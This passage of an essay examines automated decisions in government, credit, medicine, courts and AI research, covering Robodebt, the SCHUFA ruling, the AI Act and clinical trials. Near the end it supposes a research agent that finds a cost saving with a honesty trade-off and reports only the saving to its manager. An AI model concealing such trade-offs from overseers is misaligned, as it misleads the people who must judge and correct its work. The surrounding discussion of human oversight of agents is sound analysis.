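The arithmetic was correct each time, and whether someone has received too much is a question of fact, so a designer could have concluded that the Council's advice permitted full automation. The value-laden choices were about proof. Officials had sometimes used averaging before, but had generally tried to get payroll records from the employer first. The new system left people to find their own payslips, some several years old, and averaged the income of anyone who did not respond. Missing information thus created a debt under Robodebt, whereas the Nationality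 Act resolves missing information about an abandoned baby in the baby's favour.

The choice can be expressed as a threshold of certainty, like a doctor's decision to treat. If demanding money from someone who doesn't owe it is three times as bad as missing a real debt of the same size, the agency should be more than 75 per cent sure before it makes a demand. Nobody operating the scheme had to state such a figure. The law was stricter. It required evidence that the particular person owed the money, so a mismatch would not have proved Mia's debt even if nine in ten people with one had hidden income.

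Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard social security appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and kept using the method on other people. It conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a recipient named Deanna Amato. In 2021 the court approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had wrongly claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about $751 million of it. The government agreed to a further $475 million in compensation in 2025.

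The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former Queensland chief justice Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It had heard from the mothers of two young men who killed themselves after Centrelink pursued them for debts. The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging in this way did not fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging and implied that the scheme needed no new legislation.

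Computers were therefore only part of the cause. Officials and ministers chose the method and kept it after being told it was unlawful. But automation made the harm much larger. Before automation, checking payroll records took so much staff time that officials could pursue only a small fraction of the mismatches, a limit that nobody had written into the rules.

In Germany, section 35a would probably have stopped a scheme like Robodebt because no law authorised the averaging, not because the section bans automating discretion. Section 24 would also have required the agency to look for the facts itself.

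### What officials get wrong

The alternative to a program is often an official under pressure, with incomplete records and instructions to be suspicious. Britain's Windrush scandal involved the same kind of mistake as Robodebt, but made by people rather than a program. Many people who had come from Caribbean countries before 1973 had a right to live in Britain but no papers to show it. Home Office staff demanded documents for each year these people had lived in Britain, and treated those who couldn't produce them as illegal immigrants. Some lost jobs or medical treatment, and the government detained or deported others. The staff's discretion did little to protect people from a rule that put the whole burden of proof on them.

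People also apply the same law very differently. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain a gap that large. A program would treat identical files the same way, but someone would have to decide whether it should follow the strict judge, the generous one or neither.

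Hogan-Doran lists consistency, speed and lower cost among the benefits of automation, and adds the less obvious benefit that a program has no grudges or ambitions. These can lead an official to make a decision in bad faith or for an improper purpose, which Australian courts can overturn. The people who specify the program might have such motives, but a bad motive is easier to find in a published rule than in an official's mind.

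Hogan-Doran also describes the errors that automation brings. Laws change, and a program may have to apply today's law to one claim and last year's to another. Programmers who translate a statute into code also have to resolve its ambiguities. A mistake in the code affects everyone the rule applies to, whereas an official who misreads the same section harms only the people whose cases they handle, unless a manager has circulated the misreading as guidance.

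Whether consistency is worth this risk depends partly on what happens when the program is wrong. Since 2015 Austria has paid family allowance to many new parents without waiting for a claim. The registry office passes on the record of the birth, and the tax office's computer checks whether the information is complete. If it is, the office pays the allowance. If not, it writes to the parents. Like Robodebt, the system matches government records, but when those records are incomplete, parents wait for a payment instead of receiving a demand for money.

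### When a score counts as the decision

European law on automated decisions focuses on protecting the person affected. As early as 1978, two years after Weizenbaum argued that computers should not do a judge's work, a French law barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, also covers companies and agencies. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

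Article 22 has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly agreed. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still request human intervention, give their side, and contest the result. Unlike the Australian and German rules, Article 22 applies whether or not the decision involves discretion, so it would cover a simple refusal that follows from a published table.

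The word "solely" seemed to let a company avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the computer produced. The case that tested this involved SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had worked the score out. SCHUFA gave her only a general explanation and said that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

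The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice reasoned that counting only the lender's final step would leave a gap in legal protection. The lender would fall outside Article 22 because an employee took that step, and the company that knew how the score worked would say it had made no decision.

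SCHUFA's position resembles Richard Jeffrey's account of scientists, who report probabilities and leave others to act on them. That division works if the recipient weighs the probability against other things. When a lender refuses everyone below a fixed score, whoever calculates the score in effect determines the answer, even though the lender chose the cutoff. The ruling is based on what happens in practice, so it would also cover the Dutch officials who pressed a button to accept the student grant determined by the computer.

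The court did not say how much reliance is too much. A lender that refuses 98 of every 100 people with a low score clearly relies on it strongly. If it refuses 60 after looking at their income and savings, this is less clear, and a lender could have its employees overrule just enough scores to avoid the ruling. In 2025, the same court decided the case of an Austrian woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It held that people can demand a clear explanation of how the process used their data. A formula is not enough, because few people could use it to see what had counted against them.

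### Laws passed after Robodebt and SCHUFA

Australia has so far changed its law piecemeal. The Royal Commission recommended consistent legislation on automated decisions, plain-language explanations on agencies' websites, and access for independent experts to the business rules and algorithms. In October 2024 Parliament brought back the Administrative Review Council, which an earlier government had stopped funding in 2015, the year Robodebt began. The Attorney-General's Department started consulting on a general framework the next month.

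From 10 December 2026, changes to Australia's Privacy Act will require agencies and larger companies to state in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make using personal information. The duty also covers programs that do something "substantially and directly related" to making a decision, so an organisation can't avoid it by having an employee sign at the end. But Mia could learn from such a policy only that a program was involved, not that it had averaged her income.

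A computer system can keep applying an old rule after the law changes. In 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel the payments of job seekers who had not met certain requirements. Under the Council's principles, this made the decision unsuitable for automation, though it had been suitable before. But the computer system kept cancelling payments automatically until the agencies stopped it in July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2025 that this had affected 964 people.

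The EU's AI Act specifies more fully than Article 22 of the GDPR what a human overseer should be able to do. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people for public benefits, credit and dismissal from work. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, resisting the tendency to trust them too much, and overriding or stopping them. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

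These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", published by the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for some systems. The later date applies mainly to AI built into regulated products, so the rules for benefits and dismissals should take effect first.

The Act would probably not have covered Robodebt even if it had applied in Australia. Its introductory text excludes systems that only carry out rules defined entirely by people, and dividing a number by 26 is such a rule. The same text includes programs that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, so it might cover the British Nationality Act program. A law aimed at AI can therefore fail to cover a simple calculation that harms hundreds of thousands of people. Article 22 of the GDPR does not have this gap, because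 it applies to automated processing of any kind.

Britain has loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement" in more circumstances, though it keeps stricter limits for sensitive information such as health records. People must still be able to learn of the decision, comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The Act relies less on human involvement in every decision and more on the right to contest decisions, which helps only those who realise that something is wrong and have the time to pursue it.

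In September 2026 California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone. Its governor had vetoed a bill with a similar ban in 2025. Firing depends on values even when the record is accurate. For example, managers may disagree about whether to give another month to a warehouse worker who packs too slowly after an injury. The ban may still allow a manager to approve forty recommended dismissals at once. Under the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, a court could consider how often that manager rejects a recommendation.

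## Systems trained on examples in medicine, courts and research, 2012–2026

Robodebt's averaging was a written rule, so a lawyer could read it and say what was wrong with it. Many systems now used for expert work contain no such rule. Their builders supply examples, and a computer works out how to get from the input to the answer. The idea is old. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that the DENDRAL team's later program, Meta-DENDRAL, derived rules for reading mass spectra from examples. Learning from examples became the dominant approach in the field after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up.

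### Value choices in training

A neural network turns an input, such as a scan, into an output, such as a probability of cancer, using a large set of numbers called weights. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) describes how training adjusts these weights. The network makes a prediction for an example, and a formula called the loss function measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. A method called backpropagation then calculates which way to change each weight to reduce this loss. The computer adjusts the weights and repeats the process until the loss stops falling.

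A radiologist who helps train such a network only has to say which scans show cancer, not how she can tell. This removes much of the bottleneck Feigenbaum complained about and lets the network pick up tacit knowledge. But somebody still has to decide what counts as the right answer, how much each kind of mistake should add to the loss, and how high an output has to be before anyone acts on it.

The right answer in training data is often whatever people did. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025), Sokol, Fackler and Vogt write that builders mostly train medical models to mimic human decisions because this gives them something easy to score. Their main example is sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in children. The standard definition requires a suspected infection. In practice, this means a doctor has ordered a laboratory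 test. Because doctors order too many of these tests, a program trained on such records will partly predict how cautious the doctors were.

The penalty for each mistake is harder to see. Suppose 100 patients have identical scans and 10 of them have cancer. With a common loss function, the network does best by giving each patient a probability of 0.10. Now suppose the builders think that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and multiply the loss for the cancer cases by nine. The best output *p* is then the one that minimises

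−9 × 10 × ln *p* − 90 × ln(1 − *p*)

which is 0.5. A doctor who reads 0.5 on the screen as a probability will be badly misled. Clancey had found the same mixture of likelihood and importance in MYCIN's certainty factors. The builders could instead leave the loss function alone and flag every patient at or above a cut-off of 0.10, which is the treatment threshold for a ratio of nine. This would flag the same patients and keep the probability readable.

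Language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, are usually trained further on people's ratings. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank a model's answers. The team trained a second model to predict the rankings, then adjusted the language model to score well with it. The contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. Some of their disagreements were presumably about facts, but two raters who agree on every fact may still prefer different answers. If someone asks whether to move a frail parent into a care home, for example, one rater may value frankness and the other reassurance. The model's later answers reflect some average of such preferences, and no line of code sets how much weight frankness gets.

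### Health costs in place of health needs

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing time and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. The software used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict how much their care would cost the next year. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in the top 3 per cent qualified automatically, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling other patients above the 55th percentile.

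The software predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5 per cent, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic qualification, they had 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Earlier research suggests that this is partly because poorer patients find it harder to get care and partly because of how doctors and Black patients interact.

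Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

A hospital probably could not achieve the 46.5 per cent, because the simulation used illnesses that the software would have had to predict. In the full paper, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, the researchers also ran a more practical test by training new models on the hospital's own data. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the models predicted cost, and 26.7 per cent when they predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up. The second group accounted for 12.1 per cent of total costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for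 the first.

Whether predicting cost was a mistake or a value-laden choice depends on what the programme was for. If a hospital wanted to help the sickest patients, cost was a poor target, because the data show that it measured sickness badly. Cost was easier to defend if the hospital mainly wanted to save money, which the researchers accept was part of the aim. Counting conditions also involves a value judgement. A patient with mild asthma and mild eczema counts for two, while a patient with severe heart failure counts for one, so anyone who uses this target has decided, perhaps without meaning to, how illnesses compare.

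The doctors who reviewed patients corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3 per cent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2 per cent. The data did not record every administrative rule that affected enrolment, so the doctors may have had less freedom than it appears.

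### Language models as judges

Published court opinions give a language model a huge number of examples of legal reasoning. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4o would decide a case as judges do. They repeated an experiment from Spamann and Klöhn's *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), in which US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Spamann and Klöhn varied whether precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the case papers portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which was legally irrelevant.

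The defendant's character mattered more to the judges than precedent did, contrary to what law professors had predicted. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored character, much as law students had done.

Posner and Saran then repeated a second experiment with newer models, including GPT-5, in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). In the original experiment, reported in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann asked 61 federal judges which of two states' laws applied in a car accident case. Some judges had to use a fixed rule and others a looser standard.

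| Case | Who decided | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| War crimes appeal | 31 federal judges | None detectable | Rates of upholding the decision differed by 45 per cent |
| War crimes appeal | GPT-4o | Strong | None |
| Car accident | 61 federal judges | Weak at best | No evidence of any |
| Car accident | GPT-5 | Followed the law every time | None |

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They told it to consider sympathy and asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that the language model Claude wrote and they lightly edited. GPT-4o's responses sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant.

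One explanation is the model's training data. Posner said in an April 2026 lecture that models learn the "official story" found in judicial opinions, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* The judges in Spamann and Klöhn's study did not mention the defendant's character in their written reasons, even though it had affected their decisions. A model trained on such reasons would learn how judges explain their decisions, which may differ from how they reach them. The knowledge engineers who interviewed experts had the same problem.

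Following the law more strictly is better judging in some respects. If a judge is swayed by a defendant's character but writes only about precedent, the losing side cannot answer the argument that decided the case. Posner objects that law students also apply rules rigidly, and few people would want students as judges. On this view, experienced judges depart from a rule because they have learned when it gives an unjust result. But experience can also teach bad habits, and the car accident case gives this view little support. The judges often departed from the law with no sign that sympathy was the reason, and Posner said that some had made factual or legal errors. Others may have been using the freedom the looser standard gave them.

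Whether a model should ignore a defendant's character or circumstances depends largely on whether the law gives the judge discretion. In the war crimes appeal, the defendant's character had no bearing on the legal question, so ignoring it was correct. But a judge sentencing a burglar with a sick mother usually has to consider his circumstances, and a model that dismissed them would be applying the law badly. Neither experiment tested how models handle that kind of decision.

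*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compares models with judges on sentencing. It uses the judges' average sentence as the benchmark, while accepting that nobody knows the correct one. Every model came closer to the average than the judges did. The study concludes that models can be more accurate, but closeness to the average doesn't show that. Suppose three judges would give a man 6, 12 and 24 months, an average of 14, and a program gives him 15. The program is closest to the average, but if the harshest judge was right, it is nine months out. The result is good evidence that the models were consistent, which has some value when sentences vary as much as asylum decisions do.

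In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, the lawyer John Rizner describes a split over whether a contract is a promise that people ought to keep or a choice between performing and paying damages. He argues that a court or firm that selects a model for contract work in effect selects one of these views, and he recommends that lawyers disclose which model they used.

For now, judges mostly use AI as an assistant. *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (Northwestern University, 2026) describes a survey in which 22.4 per cent of federal judges used it weekly or daily, most often for legal research. Posner expects judges to rely on it more, often without saying so, but wants people to decide cases that could go either way. He would rather a person flipped the coin, "so we can argue about it". A coin is no more accurate when a person flips it, so his preference does not depend on accuracy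 and resembles Weizenbaum's claim that a defendant is owed a human decision.

### Doctors with and without AI

Medical researchers have compared doctors, AI, and doctors using AI. In a 2025 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would manage five written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. In the group's 2024 trial on diagnosis, access to GPT-4 barely raised doctors' scores, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors without it.

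These results suggest that a doctor does not always add much to a good program's answer, at least when someone else has already examined the patient and written up the case. Experts wrote the marking scheme for the 2025 trial, and there are often several defensible ways to manage a patient, so the scores partly measured agreement with specialists' own trade-offs, as they did in MYCIN's evaluation.

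A study reported in 2025 covered 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, worked on a program with OpenAI, which had an interest in a good result. The program checked clinicians' notes and decisions as they entered them. It showed green when it found no problem, yellow for a moderate concern that the clinician could ignore, and red for a serious one that the clinician had to look at. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the program made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The study did not find a clear difference in how many patients felt better afterwards.

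The Nairobi design is close to MYCIN's original plan to monitor prescriptions and warn about bad ones. It also partly addresses Sokol and colleagues' complaint that most "decision support" gives doctors a ready-made conclusion that competes with their own judgement, because the clinicians in Nairobi formed a view before they saw the program's output. But somebody had to decide what deserved a red light. Clinicians stop taking the program seriously if it shows red too often, but showing red too seldom lets dangerous mistakes through.

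The strongest evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual system, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to one in which AI first scored the risk. In the AI group, two radiologists read the scans with the highest scores and one radiologist read the rest. Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group. Results published in January 2026 covered cancers that appeared between screenings, which are often the ones that screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but screening with AI was clearly not much worse than the usual system.

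The researchers had to define "not much worse" in advance, and they set the limit at a 20 per cent increase in cancers diagnosed between screenings. Setting such a limit requires a judgement, which cannot be derived from statistics, about how many more late diagnoses would be acceptable in return for saving radiologists' time. Finding more cancers also has harms as well as benefits, because some would never have harmed the woman, and she may have unnecessary surgery.

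AI may also change how well doctors work without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland whose clinics had begun to use AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

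The Polish study is the most direct evidence so far for Bainbridge's argument that operators lose skills they no longer use, but three months is a short time to lose a skill. The doctors were also much busier in the later period, and the patients may have differed, since the study did not assign them at random. Doctors who expect a green box to appear around a growth might also look less carefully when it is missing. A missed adenoma would be just as bad for the patient, but the cause would be a change of habit rather than a loss of skill.

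### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions, without a doctor approving each one. The pilot runs under a scheme that lets the state relax its rules for a limited trial. The system covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. It checks the patient's prescription history, asks questions about their health, and either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. Doctors had to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug.

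Utah had some reason to treat prescription renewal as a procedure. A doctor has already made the diagnosis, chosen the drug and set the dose, and has presumably discussed the alternatives with the patient. Renewal is largely a matter of checking for new symptoms, other medicines, pregnancy and overdue blood tests. Delay also does harm, since people who run out of blood pressure tablets may go without.

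Renewing a prescription still requires judgement about when to stop following the earlier decision. Suppose a 78-year-old woman takes a blood pressure tablet and tells the system that she sometimes feels dizzy when she stands up. Renewing the tablet lowers her risk of a stroke but may raise her risk of a fall. A rule that refers every dizzy patient to a doctor makes it less likely that a side effect is missed, but some of those patients will wait weeks for an appointment and run out of tablets. Whoever sets the rule has to weigh missed side effects against gaps in treatment. A doctor might also use the renewal to ask whether she still wants the drug, which a checklist for continuing it would not cover.

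The 250 reviewed cases can show whether doctors would have renewed the same prescriptions, but they are less useful for detecting rare harms. If the system made a serious mistake once in every 500 renewals, doctors would have about a 61 per cent chance of seeing none in the first 250.

### Research at OpenAI and Anthropic

The companies that build these systems also use them for their own research. In "Research acceleration", published in September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. By this it meant a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks and complete those that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities".

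In the same month, Anthropic published a post on measuring the pace of AI development. The company reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised this work.

Both companies measured themselves and sell the systems in question. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models for the ratings. A percentage of research is also hard to interpret, because it depends on how the company divides the work and what it counts as leading. If the method stayed the same, a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent in six months is too big to dismiss as a quirk of rating, but outsiders can learn little from the 26 per cent figure alone.

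An independent test had less favourable results. In "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who originally worked on the questions rejected both results. The test covered only two cases and used an older model, so it is weak evidence about the systems of September, but it suggests that running experiments and judging their worth are different abilities.

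OpenAI describes people setting priorities while a machine does well-defined tasks, which is the old split between ends and means. King, who built a robot that formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast genes, likewise thinks that human scientists are still better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable". But carrying out a task can also require setting priorities. Suppose a manager asks for a cheaper way to train a model, and an agent finds one that saves 30 per cent but makes the model slightly more likely to mislead users. Whether the agent reports this, runs another week of tests or drops the method depends on how it weighs honesty against cost, and the manager may learn only about the saving.

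More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's report on the announcement, "OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI". This suggests that researchers did more than start the tasks, though they may have been fixing technical problems rather than choosing between aims.

### Whether the approver chooses

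Experiments on over-reliance give reason to doubt that having a person approve a system's advice is enough to keep that person in charge. In a 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with advice from a language model. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate mistakes into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for those who received only sound advice.

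Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong suggestions from AI. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists classified mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified 80 per cent correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 45 per cent.

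A research manager may be worse placed than these doctors. If she supervises ten agents, and each takes an hour to finish a task that would take a person a day, she receives 80 results in an eight-hour shift and has six minutes for each. She will probably read the summaries, check whatever looks odd and approve the rest. She may have to use another model to flag odd results, in which case that model's training also affects what she approves.

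Planting mistakes, as Qazi and Dratsch did, would show whether the manager catches errors of fact, but not whether she makes the value-laden choices, because those have no right answer to check against. To test that, a company could send the same proposals to two managers, one who cares most about speed and one who cares most about safety. If both approve nearly everything, someone else is making the choices, most likely whoever trained the agents and wrote their instructions.
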